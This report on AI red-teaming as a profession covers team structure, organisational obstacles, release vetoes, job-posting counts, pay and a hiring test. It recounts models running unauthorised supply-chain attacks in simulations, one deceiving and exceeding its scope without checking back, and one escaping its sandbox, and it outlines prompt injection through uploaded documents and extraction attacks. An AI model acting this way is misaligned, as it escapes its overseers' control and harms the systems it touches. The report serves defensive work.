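Recent models have made it harder to separate safety from security by intent. In September 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without authorisation, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that the target relies on. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, this behaviour is a safety problem because OpenAI didn't intend it, but the targets of such an attack would need the same defences as against a human intruder. AISI's red team works on both safety and security, from cyber evaluations to attacks on the monitors that AI companies use to watch their models.

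If the teams merge, a manager from security may neglect the user in distress, because that case has no attacker, while one from safety may be too satisfied with the 2%. Separate teams keep their own standards, but they can pass a report like the email incident back and forth for weeks, and each team's tests can pass while the product as a whole fails. On balance, it seems best to keep the specialists in separate teams but give them one queue for incidents and one release decision. This preserves the difference in methods, the strongest part of Lin and colleagues' case, and outsiders don't have to work out which team to contact.

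### Obstacles inside organisations

A table that clearly assigns responsibilities won't help if managers don't want to hear the findings. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat, Discord and referrals from interviewees. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

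The 15 participants had an average age of 26, and only two were women. Six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for outside testing firms and two were on government projects. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and none had more than four years.

Ren and colleagues name three obstacles, including organisational resistance, which arises when testing comes so late that acting on a serious finding would be expensive. Eleven participants said testing began after the software was built, and four described it starting just before release. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team got into a weather-forecasting system through a backdoor and paused its sensors. Managers at first thought the fake disaster warnings from the attack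 might make good social media promotion, but they later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders couldn't fix it.

Organisational inertia means that the way testers work leads them to find few faults in an unsafe system. Testers who work with the developers every day know how the model was trained, and start looking for the faults the developers already expect. One manager told testers to avoid any attack documented online, assuming engineers would have fixed it. This was bad advice, since ordinary criminals are likely to try published attacks first. Outside experts didn't always help either. Psychologists advised on a therapy app, but their standard questionnaires confused or annoyed users when an AI sent them.

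The third obstacle, which Ren and colleagues call "organizational mediocracy", is doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. A risk expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would aim to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety.

The testers were usually junior and outnumbered. One government project set six junior red teamers against 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal help with the strain of viewing harmful material. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. Often the same person both attacked a system and proposed the repairs.

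In one of the better examples, a team arranged for a human counsellor to step in when someone testing its therapy app showed signs of distress. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, while changes are still easy to make, and learning from both vulnerable and malicious users. One firm already recruits aggressive users to attack its systems alongside professionals.

The study is good evidence that these obstacles exist, and its details are hard to get elsewhere because companies seldom let staff talk about failed tests. It can't show how common the obstacles are, because participants who recommend one another may share employers and opinions. Junior testers also don't always know why a manager overruled them, and the keyword lists partly reflect Chinese regulation. Without a comparison group, the study gives no reason to think Chinese companies are worse than others. Resistance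 to late findings is probably the result that applies most widely, because rework is expensive everywhere.

### The power to stop a release

Any division of responsibility should be judged mainly by whether a finding can stop a release. In a public example, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

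These are alignment faults. Nobody had to break in or write anything abusive, so a company where only the security team could block a release might have released the model. OpenAI gave up a flagship product within weeks of its launch, which is much stronger evidence that its alignment tests matter than a policy document would be.

The cancellation is still only one case, and the safety staff have no formal veto. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. It's unclear from the cancellation alone whether safety staff won an argument or everyone agreed from the start. A case in which the leaders badly wanted to go ahead and couldn't would be more informative.

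The bar is also partly a matter of judgement. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But it describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control, the category closest to these faults, as exploratory. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a useful check, but the check's value depends on how well the predecessor behaved. If the predecessor was GPT-6 Astra, the model in the AI Security Institute's simulations, the standard wasn't especially high.

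A veto at release can also come too late, because a model may do damage while still inside the company. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the need for stronger safeguards to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early signs that an upcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

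OpenAI has since proposed making the decision earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes controls at three stages: isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. Checks at each stage would also reduce the resistance that Ren and colleagues found, because a team that hears about a flaw early has less finished work to defend.

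Employers can refuse to adopt a supplier's new model, though most can't stop its release. The sales manager's company could keep its assistant on the old version, rerun its saved attacks against the new one, and switch only after the executive in charge has seen the results. That executive should write down beforehand which results would block the change, because a limit is much easier to set before anyone announces a launch date. If the executive later overrides the limit, the company should record why and who accepted the risk.

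## Estimating demand and setting pay

There is no reliable count of AI red-team jobs. The published figures measure related things, such as cybersecurity postings that contain the word "AI", but people quote them as measures of demand for testers who attack models. Before using such a figure, it helps to check what its publisher counted, where and over what period, and what the publisher sells.

LinkedIn's best-known figure this year is of very little use for estimating demand for red teamers. Its chief executive, Daniel Shapero, told a conference that postings related to AI safety had risen 91% in twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news article. LinkedIn, which sells job adverts, may be right about the growth, but the figure comes without a number of postings, so the rise could be from 100 to 191 or from 10,000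 to 19,100. "AI safety" here also covers everyone from technical researchers to policy analysts, including people who enforce rules on child protection.

### The largest count of postings

CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) has a much clearer method. CyberSN, a staffing and workforce-data firm, took deduplicated US listings from the data provider JobSpikr and sorted them by the work they described instead of by job title, which is sensible in a field where titles mean so little. It counted 235,786 cybersecurity postings in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4% from 320,210 a year earlier.

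The count covers adverts, so it doesn't measure how many people employers hired. The fall also looks worse than it is because 2025 was unusually strong. The 2026 total is only about 4% below the 2024 total (Zorz, 2026, *The cyber talent shortage?*). The result is easier to believe because it comes from a staffing firm, which has little to gain from announcing that employers are advertising fewer jobs.

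Whether cybersecurity job postings rose or fell in early 2026 depends on the comparison period. CyberSN counted fewer postings in each of the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. But its annual totals imply about 72,100 postings in the last quarter of 2025 and roughly 78,600 in each quarter of 2026, a rise of about 9% from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. ClearanceJobs (2026), in an article about a *New York Times* report, puts the rise in cybersecurity postings for that first quarter at 11%. This fits CyberSN's data fairly well if the comparison is with the previous quarter, but conflicts with it if the comparison is with a year earlier.

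A count of job postings can also grow because it covers more job boards. EconoTimes' *Canadian Cybersecurity Postings Rise as Junior Share Falls to 1.5%* (2026) reports that a Canadian count rose to 728 in the third quarter, but the network that produced it warned that it had widened its coverage of job boards. CyberSN's sources have changed too. *Which Top Cybersecurity Role of 2024 Was Featured in 64,000+ Job Postings?* (Crouse, 2025) describes an earlier edition that drew on 30 major job boards. Comparisons between years should therefore take every figure from the latest edition.

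### Why one count of AI skills doubled and another didn't

CyberSN found AI or machine learning terms in 14.6% of the 2026 postings, down slightly from 15.1% a year earlier. Because the total number of postings shrank, the number containing those terms fell from about 48,000 to about 34,000.

The AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the job site Indeed, found the opposite. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that 28.5% of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries required AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, double the 14.2% of a year earlier. The consortium also found 9.5% more cybersecurity postings overall than a year before.

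Part of the disagreement comes from the dates, since the two periods overlap only from January to March 2026. Geography probably explains little of it. If the United States supplied half of the G7's postings and matched CyberSN's 14.6%, the other six countries would have to average about 42%.

Definitions are a more likely cause. The consortium describes these postings as "requiring" AI skills, but Indeed identified them by keyword. A longer keyword list would match more postings, as would a narrower definition of cybersecurity jobs. For example, a list that included the names of AI products would match an advert for an analyst whose office uses one.

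CyberSN's share may also be starting to climb, since it reached 20.0% in September. Coker (2026) reports in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* that adverts for cyber data scientists jumped from 247 in August to 667 in September. Most such adverts mention AI, so the jump contributed to the increase in share, but it is only big enough to explain a percentage point or two.

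The consortium's members sell AI products, recruitment services and training, so they benefit if AI skills seem indispensable, though their figure could still be right. An employer can use either series to track change over time, but not by taking the starting point from one and the end point from the other.

### Using AI and securing it

Neither series distinguishes between jobs that secure AI and jobs that only use it. A penetration tester might use a model to write attack code against an ordinary website, and the job advert would still mention AI. In SANS Institute's 2026 AI survey, 61% of practitioners used AI in red-team work.

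Even specialist job lists mix AI red-teaming with other security work. In 2026, the cyberjobs.ai page *AI Red Teaming & Offensive Security* listed 20 openings. One was for an "AI Engineer - Pentesting Agent", a title that suggests building an AI to attack other systems. Another was for an engineer to test OpenAI's hardware. The quickest way to classify a posting is to check what the person would attack.

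CyberSN's figures can at least set an upper limit on the number of AI red-team openings in its offensive security category. That category makes up 4.6% of its postings, or about 10,800, and 23.3% of those mention AI. The limit is therefore about 2,500, unless some adverts describe AI red-teaming without using any AI term. The true number is probably much lower, because the 2,500 include jobs for testers who only use AI, and the category covers application security engineers as well as penetration testers and red teamers.

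Reading a random sample of these adverts would give a better estimate. If 15 out of 50 involved attacking AI systems, the best estimate would be 30% of 2,500, or 750. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be between about 430 and 1,070, but that range is still more useful than the ceiling. The estimate would still miss AI red-team jobs that CyberSN files elsewhere, such as research posts at AI laboratories.

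The share of offensive security job postings that mention AI rose by 4.8 percentage points from 2025 to 2026, but this may not reflect growing demand, because offensive postings fell overall. If they fell by more than about a fifth, fewer of them mentioned AI in 2026 than in 2025.

Recent changes give job-seekers some reason for caution. Between the second and third quarters, postings fell by 26.6% for penetration testers and 12.4% for red teamers, but rose by 9.9% for application security engineers. The contract share of offensive security postings rose by 4.5 percentage points over the year, to 9.7%. Employers may be buying more attack work by the project, as the bank with two AI systems would, but the number of contracts may not have grown, because the total number of offensive postings is shrinking.

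The measured share of jobs open to newcomers also depends on how "entry level" is defined. CyberSN classifies 10.4% of offensive security postings as entry level, and 9.5% of all cybersecurity postings. *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the consortium looked for junior job titles instead and found them on only 0.7% of postings. Few employers put "junior" in a title, so 0.7% probably understates the share of openings for beginners.

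The consortium's data include one figure on red teaming. AI red-teaming appears as a skill in 27% of "agent-tagged" cybersecurity postings, meaning those that Indeed and its partner Cornerstone linked to AI agents. The figure is not a share of all cybersecurity postings, and a posting that lists the skill may be for an engineer who would rarely use it.

### Thousands of postings or hundreds

SANS has published two counts that seem to conflict. *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (SANS Institute, 2026) reports that Lee, SANS's chief AI officer, found more than 2,500 active postings for AI/ML security engineers on 21 March. In October, Geller described SANS's new tracker as listing hundreds of AI security roles across several kinds of job.

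Lee says only that the number comes from "job platforms" and gives no further method. A keyword search on a large job site can return loose matches, the same job advertised in several cities, and copies posted by recruiters. SANS checked postings at their source for its careers guide, which would produce a smaller and more trustworthy number.

CyberSN's data offer a rough check. It counted about 2,400 postings for AI security engineers in nine months, up 268.3% from a year earlier, which implies about 650 in the earlier period. These are mostly defensive jobs and make up about 1% of all its postings. With roughly 270 new postings a month, about 400 would have been open at any one time if each stayed open for six weeks. For 2,500 to be open at once, each would have had to stay open for more than nine months.

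The comparison isn't exact, because Lee may have searched worldwide and CyberSN covers only the United States. Still, hundreds of openings at a time seems a better estimate for the American market than thousands. Demand for AI security engineers is growing quickly, but an applicant who wants to stay in one city may find only a handful of suitable jobs.

### Surveys of employers

A survey can show how many organisations have created a kind of role, but not how many people hold it, because an organisation with one specialist counts the same as one with 20. SANS surveyed 947 people for its workforce report, 56% of them in North America. Most were security leaders, and the rest worked in recruitment or had both responsibilities. The often-quoted 34% who had filled an "AI/ML security specialist" role is a share of the organisations that were adding roles. If those organisations are the 72% that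 SC Media reported, about 24% of the whole sample had filled the role.

SANS also found that 60% of organisations considered a lack of skills a bigger problem than a lack of staff. SANS sells training and so has an interest in this result, but it may still be accurate.

The definition of a role can affect an estimate of demand more than the sample does. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search found a head of AI security at 65% of organisations with revenue of at least $10 billion. Only 18% had a dedicated post, and the other 47% had added the role to another leader's job. Among organisations with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, 9% had the role in either form.

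Small collections of postings can be a worse guide to demand than surveys. Security Careers Help's *What 640 Cybersecurity Job Postings Reveal* (2026) reports that offence has overtaken defence, based on 79 offensive postings, 35 of them for AI red teaming. Its "traditional defensive" group consists of categories such as security operations and network security, and leaving enough defensive jobs out of such a comparison will put offence ahead. In CyberSN's far larger count, defence accounts for 41.5% of postings and offence for 4.6%.

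### What employers offer

Pay is easier to check than demand because many employers include a range in the job advert. The cyberjobs.ai page shows base pay for 17 of its 20 openings. The list below gives some of those 17 in order of maximum pay, lowest first, except for the British post, which is in pounds.

| Employer and post | Base pay per year |
|---|---|
| 10a Labs, AI Red Teamer | $70,000–90,000 |
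| UK AI Security Institute, Cybersecurity Engineer | £65,000–145,000 |
| Google DeepMind, Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team | $166,000–244,000 |
| Robinhood, Staff Offensive Security Engineer (Bellevue, Washington) | $217,000–255,000 |
| Anthropic, Security Engineer, Offensive Security | $300,000–320,000 |
| Google DeepMind, Security Lead, Agentic Red Team | $248,000–349,000 |
| Anthropic, Offensive Security Research Engineer, Safeguards | $320,000–405,000 |
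| OpenAI, Researcher, Automated Red Teaming | $295,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI, Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products | $347,000–490,000 |
| Anthropic, Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy) | $320,000–850,000 |

The top of the last range is more than nine times the top of the first. Much of that gap exists because the jobs belong to different professions. The 10a Labs job is mostly writing, while Anthropic's research engineer could probably get a job developing models instead.

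Pay also depends heavily on the employer. Casco Security, a start-up, offers a base of $200,000 for an offensive security engineer, while OpenAI offers at least $347,000 for an engineer who tests its agent products. The duties won't be identical, but both jobs draw on people with similar training, and frontier laboratories can afford to outbid most other employers for them.

Pay rises with seniority within an employer. The midpoint of Google DeepMind's pay range for a security lead is about 45% above the midpoint for a senior engineer on the same red team. IANS and Artico found that experience affected pay for the same role more than location or company size did. Coker reports that security staff in the largest companies with eight to 15 years' experience earned about $35,000 more than those with less. The gap between early-career staff and those with more than 16 years' experience was about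 $50,000. These differences are small compared with the pay gap between a testing contractor and a laboratory.

A wide pay range usually covers several levels of seniority, so the maximum is a poor guide to a typical offer. Anthropic's four research posts on the list, three of them on its Frontier Red Team, all start at $320,000, but their maximums run from $405,000 to $850,000. An applicant who meets the minimum requirements can expect an offer near the bottom of the range, and $850,000 isn't the going rate for employers to match.

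An average of the whole list would be misleading too, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for half of the openings. The median of the ranges' midpoints is about $310,000 with those three companies and about $200,000 without them. Currencies also need checking. The list gives a Robinhood job in Toronto as $191,250 to $225,000, and if those are Canadian dollars, the job pays much less than its equivalent in Bellevue.

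### Base pay, bonus and shares

Base pay is the part of a pay package that an employee can count on. A bonus may depend on performance. Shares may take years to vest, may rise or fall in value, and may be hard to sell if the company is private.

InternetUA reports that Google advertised a job for a strategist on child and family safety policy with a salary of up to $239,000, plus a bonus of up to 20% and shares. At the top salary and with the full bonus, the job would pay about $287,000 in cash. If another company advertised "$280,000 total compensation" for similar work, its offer would look higher than Google's $239,000 but could be worth less.

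A hiring manager should therefore compare base salary with base salary and list the bonus and shares separately. For shares, it is useful to know the value granted per year and when the employee can first sell any. An applicant can ask for both before accepting.

Salary sites often blur these distinctions. Orbyt's *AI Security Roles* gives a median base salary of $195,000 for an "AI Security & Red Teaming Specialist", with a range of $145,000 to $255,000, and credits its own "Orbyt Intelligence". The whole range is far above the pay for the 10a Labs job and below the pay for the OpenAI and Anthropic posts, so a figure that combines such different jobs may not be accurate for any of them.

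SANS's earlier pay figures had a similar problem. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* reports pay of up to $220,000 for an AI red team specialist, alongside a SANS review of British vacancies on LinkedIn. It isn't clear why jobs in Britain would have salaries in dollars, or whether the figures include bonuses. SANS's September guide is better because it uses only pay that employers disclosed and gives the basis next to every range.

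Figures from certificate sellers deserve even more suspicion. GSDC's *The full AI cybersecurity jobs brief* (2026) includes a salary table for five roles and the claim that a single GSDC credential "opens all five". The roles range from security operations to machine learning engineering, and employers are unlikely to accept one multiple-choice exam as preparation for all of them. A salary figure shouldn't influence an offer unless it comes with a date, a place, a sample and a definition of pay.

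### Setting the bank's offer

The bank that needs one AI security engineer can start with what it pays its application security engineers. In the consortium's report, the median advertised salary for US cybersecurity postings that required AI skills was 14.9% above the median for all cybersecurity postings. If the bank pays its application security engineers $150,000, it could add the same premium and estimate the new salary at about $172,000.

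This is only a first estimate, because the premium doesn't come from comparing otherwise identical jobs. Postings that ask for AI skills may also ask for more experience or be in more expensive cities. If they do ask for more experience, a bank that added 14.9% for AI skills and another $35,000 for experience would be paying for some of that experience twice. Broader comparisons are even less suitable. LinkedIn puts the typical US posting for an AI job at about $177,000, against $80,000 for other jobs, but those other jobs include shop assistants and receptionists as well as engineers.

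The bank should then check its estimate against about five current postings from employers that compete for the same people, such as other banks, insurers and local software companies. It should read each posting on the employer's own site, since job boards can be out of date, and note the location, seniority and basis of pay. Robinhood's range of $217,000 to $255,000 is a useful reference, but it is for a "staff" role, which is a senior grade at technology companies, and a bank in a cheaper city may not need to match it. Laboratory salaries are mostly irrelevant because the bank isn't hiring anyone to research models.

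If the comparable postings cluster around $190,000, the bank should raise its offer or relax its requirements. Keeping the salary at $172,000 while also requiring published jailbreaks would attract very few applicants. The advert should give the base range the bank would actually pay, perhaps $180,000 to $200,000, and state any bonus separately. The bank should also check what it pays its existing application security engineers, who will see the advert and may reasonably ask why a colleague with similar skills earns $40,000 more.

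## Choosing between security-trained and machine-learning-trained candidates

The bank's advert for an AI security engineer accepts solid experience in either application security or building software on language models, so it will attract two different kinds of applicant. Adverts for red teamers also accept either background. Neither is better for every job. Researchers have documented the gap between the two fields, but in the studies below they didn't have people from both attack the same system. An employer can make that comparison itself with a short paid test, and should give most weight to the skills its present team lacks.

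### What each background brings

Security work teaches people to begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and which route would be easiest. It also teaches them to turn a weakness into access, stay within an agreed scope and write reports that get problems fixed. Sinha and colleagues say that when a red team reports a fault, it must demonstrate the fault and argue fairly for the risk it poses.

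Candidates trained in machine learning know how training data shape a model, how to build a repeatable test of its behaviour, and how many attempts they need to estimate a success rate reliably. If an attack works 3% of the time, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 74% chance of seeing them all fail, and will then probably call the system safe. With 100 attempts, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 5%. These candidates are also more likely to know whether a fault comes from the model or from the software around it, which determines who has to fix it.

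Suppose an insurer trains a chatbot on old customer letters and lets it look up claims. A machine learning engineer might ask the chatbot for another customer's claim in 500 different ways, succeed five times, and recommend more training. A penetration tester would probably inspect the requests that go to the claims database, notice that the database never checks who is asking, and fetch any claim without using the model, which training the model could not prevent.

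The penetration tester, though, might well miss that an extraction attack might recover some of the letters the model was trained on. The logins work, the permissions are correct, and the logs show an ordinary customer typing ordinary sentences. The machine learning engineer would type the opening of a typical complaint, collect a few hundred continuations, and find a real person's address in some of them. The insurer would then have to remove personal details from the letters and retrain the model.

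A machine learning job title doesn't guarantee this knowledge. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) describes an engineer whose company offered its models through a public interface. The engineer thought an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to feed a model misleading inputs, but anyone using the interface could have tried. It also describes a data scientist in banking who trusted the security team to stop attacks on models that clients could query, but ordinary security controls don't prevent a client from extracting data through permitted queries.

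### Early studies of the gap

Security staff also had gaps in their knowledge of machine learning. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer who built the models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person, at each of 28 organisations. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted attacks on models, probably because they would expect that of ordinary software from a large company.

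Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of such attacks, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. (The paper's introduction says 25 of 28, but its results table supports the lower figure.) The interviewers all worked at Microsoft, which sells security products and machine learning services, so they had some interest in finding a need. But 22 of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, so the average company was probably less prepared.

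Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed machine learning practitioners online between July and October 2020 for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. Of the 83 whose answers they analysed, 24% had never heard of any of four attacks on models, even with a short explanation of each. About 65% called securing their models important or very important, but they knew no more about it than the others. Awareness rose with years of machine learning work but didn't vary with level of education, so a doctorate isn't evidence of security knowledge. The respondents were unpaid volunteers who had been told the survey's subject, which suggests that practitioners in general knew even less.

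Mink and colleagues avoided that problem by recruiting 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security. Nearly half didn't know about attacks on models, and only one had built a defence. One engineer considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Several assumed security or IT colleagues would protect the models, although the two groups rarely worked together. Many interviewees built things like sales forecasts, so they weren't much like the people who now apply for red-team jobs.

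Some of this indifference may have been reasonable. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and 24 (17.3%) reported that someone had got around an AI system or workflow. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself, and two of those doubted it was deliberate. In one of the clearer cases, workers who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the job because they feared automation would replace them, a problem any security manager would recognise.

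*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) offers the explanation that companies gave outsiders little access to their models, which left little to attack. That explanation is reasonable for an internal sales forecasting model but weak for a chatbot that anyone can type into or an agent that reads email from strangers.

In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they knew machine learning, 34.5% said they knew security, and 17.3% said they knew both fields and the security of machine learning. The real share who knew all three was probably lower, because respondents rated themselves and the researchers recruited partly in a community for a model-security tool. An employer who insists on all three will have few applicants to choose from.

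### What newer studies add

The most direct recent evidence is also the weakest. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. People with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no statistically significant difference. But ten of the 12 had worked with machine learning, leaving only two for comparison, and the result for machine learning experience narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (0.056 against 0.05). The study therefore can't show that such experience makes no difference. It also measured worry about attacks, not the ability to carry them out.

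For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts for testing language models. All had a computer science background, and 15 were PhD students. Attacking models is part of their work, whereas practitioners with similar backgrounds once left security to someone else.

Their training still influenced how they approached red teaming. Twenty treated it as a search through a very large space of possible prompts, and judged an attack method by measures such as its success rate and how much of that space it covered. The other two, who came from language processing, treated it as detecting bad content. Nineteen tested single prompts instead of whole conversations, although a model that refuses a blunt request may comply after several innocent-looking turns. None had worked on red teaming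 with a specialist from outside computing.

These habits are worth asking about in an interview, but the study doesn't show that machine-learning-trained testers neglect software faults. It excluded projects about security exploits and code generation, and only three interviewees worked in industry.

Employers influence testers' habits too. Ren and colleagues found that in China, outside contractors described red teaming as simulating hackers, while staff at technology companies talked more about evaluating how a system responds. A hiring manager may therefore learn as much from where a candidate last worked as from their degree.

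### Retraining people or mixing them

The case for teaching machine learning to hackers comes mostly from the security field. The SANS Institute found from job adverts that most AI security work extends existing jobs, which supports the case. A recruiter quoted in *Hiring for the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) has likewise seen some businesses add AI-specific roles within their security teams. But both findings show what employers look for, not who does the work well. Sinha and colleagues make a better argument, that attackers prefer the weakest part of a system, but they would also accept the reverse, an AI red team that adds security expertise.

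Mink and colleagues want companies to promote people within machine learning teams who will argue for security, and Kakkad and colleagues want security taught in machine learning courses. The evidence for teaching security to machine learning staff is mixed. Several of Mink's interviewees wanted to learn more once they heard that models could be attacked, but others still thought the subject was outside their field. An employer choosing a researcher to retrain should look for someone who has already tried to break something.

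Majumdar and colleagues argue for mixed teams, in which technical staff look for faults in the model, policy experts identify conflicts with regulation, and specialists in a field judge the likely practical effects. *Reality Check* (2025) also says that red teaming needs varied backgrounds because the possible harms are so broad. Interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues provide some support. One interviewee described asking a model, in English and in Chinese, whether long phone use would harm the user's eyesight. The English answer was sarcastic and said blindness was inevitable, while the Chinese one told the user not to worry. A tester who read only one language would have missed the contrast. Another interviewee said that a model that is safe in any single language can fail when a sentence mixes several.

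Linguists and psychologists don't always improve a test, as Ren and colleagues found with the therapy app's questionnaires. These specialists are most useful when they help decide what counts as harm and how a real person would behave. A small employer can hire them for a few days when a product needs it.

A security-trained person is usually the better first hire for a company that rents its model and connects it to its own data, because most of the faults the company can fix are in the software around the model. A company that trains its own models has more reason to start with someone trained in machine learning. In both cases, the second hire should probably come from the other background.

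### A paid test for both kinds of candidate

Suppose the bank has added enough AI systems to need its own red teamer. It could build a small, deliberately flawed chatbot for an imaginary bank, give it invented customer data, and run it on an isolated machine. Each candidate gets a fresh copy, written permission to attack it, and four hours to work, paid at the bank's contractor rate. Candidates may use AI tools, as they would on the job, and all have the same spending limit.

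The bank plants three faults in its chatbot. The balance lookup accepts any account number, which is a fault of the application. Instructions hidden in an uploaded document can make the chatbot send the conversation to an outside address. In about one conversation in ten, the model promises a refund that the bank doesn't offer, and measuring that rate takes repeated attempts. As a decoy, the bank also has the chatbot produce an "administrator password" that opens nothing when a user presses for long enough.

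Graders mark four things out of ten:

- **Discovery:** how many of the real faults the candidate found, including any that the bank didn't plant.
- **Reproduction:** whether a grader can follow the instructions on a fresh copy and get the same result. For the refund, the candidate should give the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.
- **Severity:** whether the candidate worked out who could use the fault, what they would need and what they would gain.
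- **Writing:** whether a developer who has never met the candidate could start on a fix after reading one page.

The decoy helps assess how well candidates judge severity. A good candidate tries the password before reporting it. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees warned that jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model asked for bomb instructions may make them up. Sinha and colleagues repeat a related criticism, that jailbreak research often ignores whether the attacker could have found the same material with a web search.

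An interview about a past finding then covers what can't be tested in four hours. The interviewer asks what the candidate first thought was happening, which other explanations they ruled out, how often the attack worked, and whether the fix held. Candidates who can't discuss client work can use a public finding or change the details. Those who freely name a former client and its unfixed fault show poor judgment about confidentiality.

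The same test works for people with neither background, such as self-taught contest winners, and it is better evidence than a certificate. It is still only a sensible proposal, so the bank should keep the scores and, after a year, compare them with the work of the people it hired.

### Two candidates, two answers

Imagine a penetration tester and a machine learning engineer both take the test. The penetration tester finds all three faults and ignores the fake password, but tries the refund conversation only three times and reports that false promises happen "sometimes". The machine learning engineer runs that conversation 200 times, gets 23 false promises and supplies a script to repeat the runs. But the engineer misses the balance lookup and reports the fake password as critical.

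| | Penetration tester | Machine learning engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 8 | 6 |
| Reproduction | 5 | 9 |
| Severity | 8 | 4 |
| Writing | 7 | 6 |
| **Average, equal weights** | **7.00** | **6.25** |
| **Average, reproduction 50%, discovery 20%, severity 15%, writing 15%** | **6.35** | **7.20** |

The penetration tester scores higher when all four criteria have equal weight, but the engineer does when reproduction gets half the weight. If the other three criteria split the remaining weight equally, the engineer comes out ahead once reproduction gets more than about 37%.

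The right weights depend on who already works for the employer. This bank employs penetration testers, who would very likely find the balance lookup and could tell the engineer that the password is fake. Nobody on its staff can say how often a model misbehaves, so the heavier weight on reproduction makes sense and the bank should choose the engineer. A start-up with no security staff should choose the penetration tester. Either employer has to set the weights before anyone opens the submissions, because afterwards it is easy to choose weights that favour the candidate everyone liked.

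The scores are also less exact than they look. The gap with equal weights comes from just three marks out of 40, and two graders could easily differ by that much. The bank should have one grader from each background score the work separately, and use the interview to decide when the totals are close.

### Signs of a bad test or a bad hire

A tempting mistake is to reward a clever jailbreak that nobody can reproduce. A screenshot of a chatbot swearing is memorable, but without the full conversation, the model version and the number of failed attempts, a developer can't check whether a fix has worked. Majumdar and colleagues warn against treating red teaming as a hunt for clever "gotcha" flags. A test that awards a point for every successful prompt encourages this, because 40 rewordings of one trick will outscore a single report about the balance lookup.

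A test is also bad if every planted fault favors candidates with the same background, or if the answers are already online. An unpaid, week-long task on the employer's real product is free consulting, and good candidates will rightly refuse it.

The worst sign in a candidate is attacking something outside the agreed scope, however impressive the result. Rating every finding as critical is another bad sign, because developers soon stop reading such reports. So is recommending the same remedy for everything, whether that is retraining the model or adding a filter. The interviewer can check by asking about one of the candidate's findings that turned out to be wrong. Anyone who has done this work for long has had one and should be able to explain how they discovered the error.

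## Training and certifying AI red teamers

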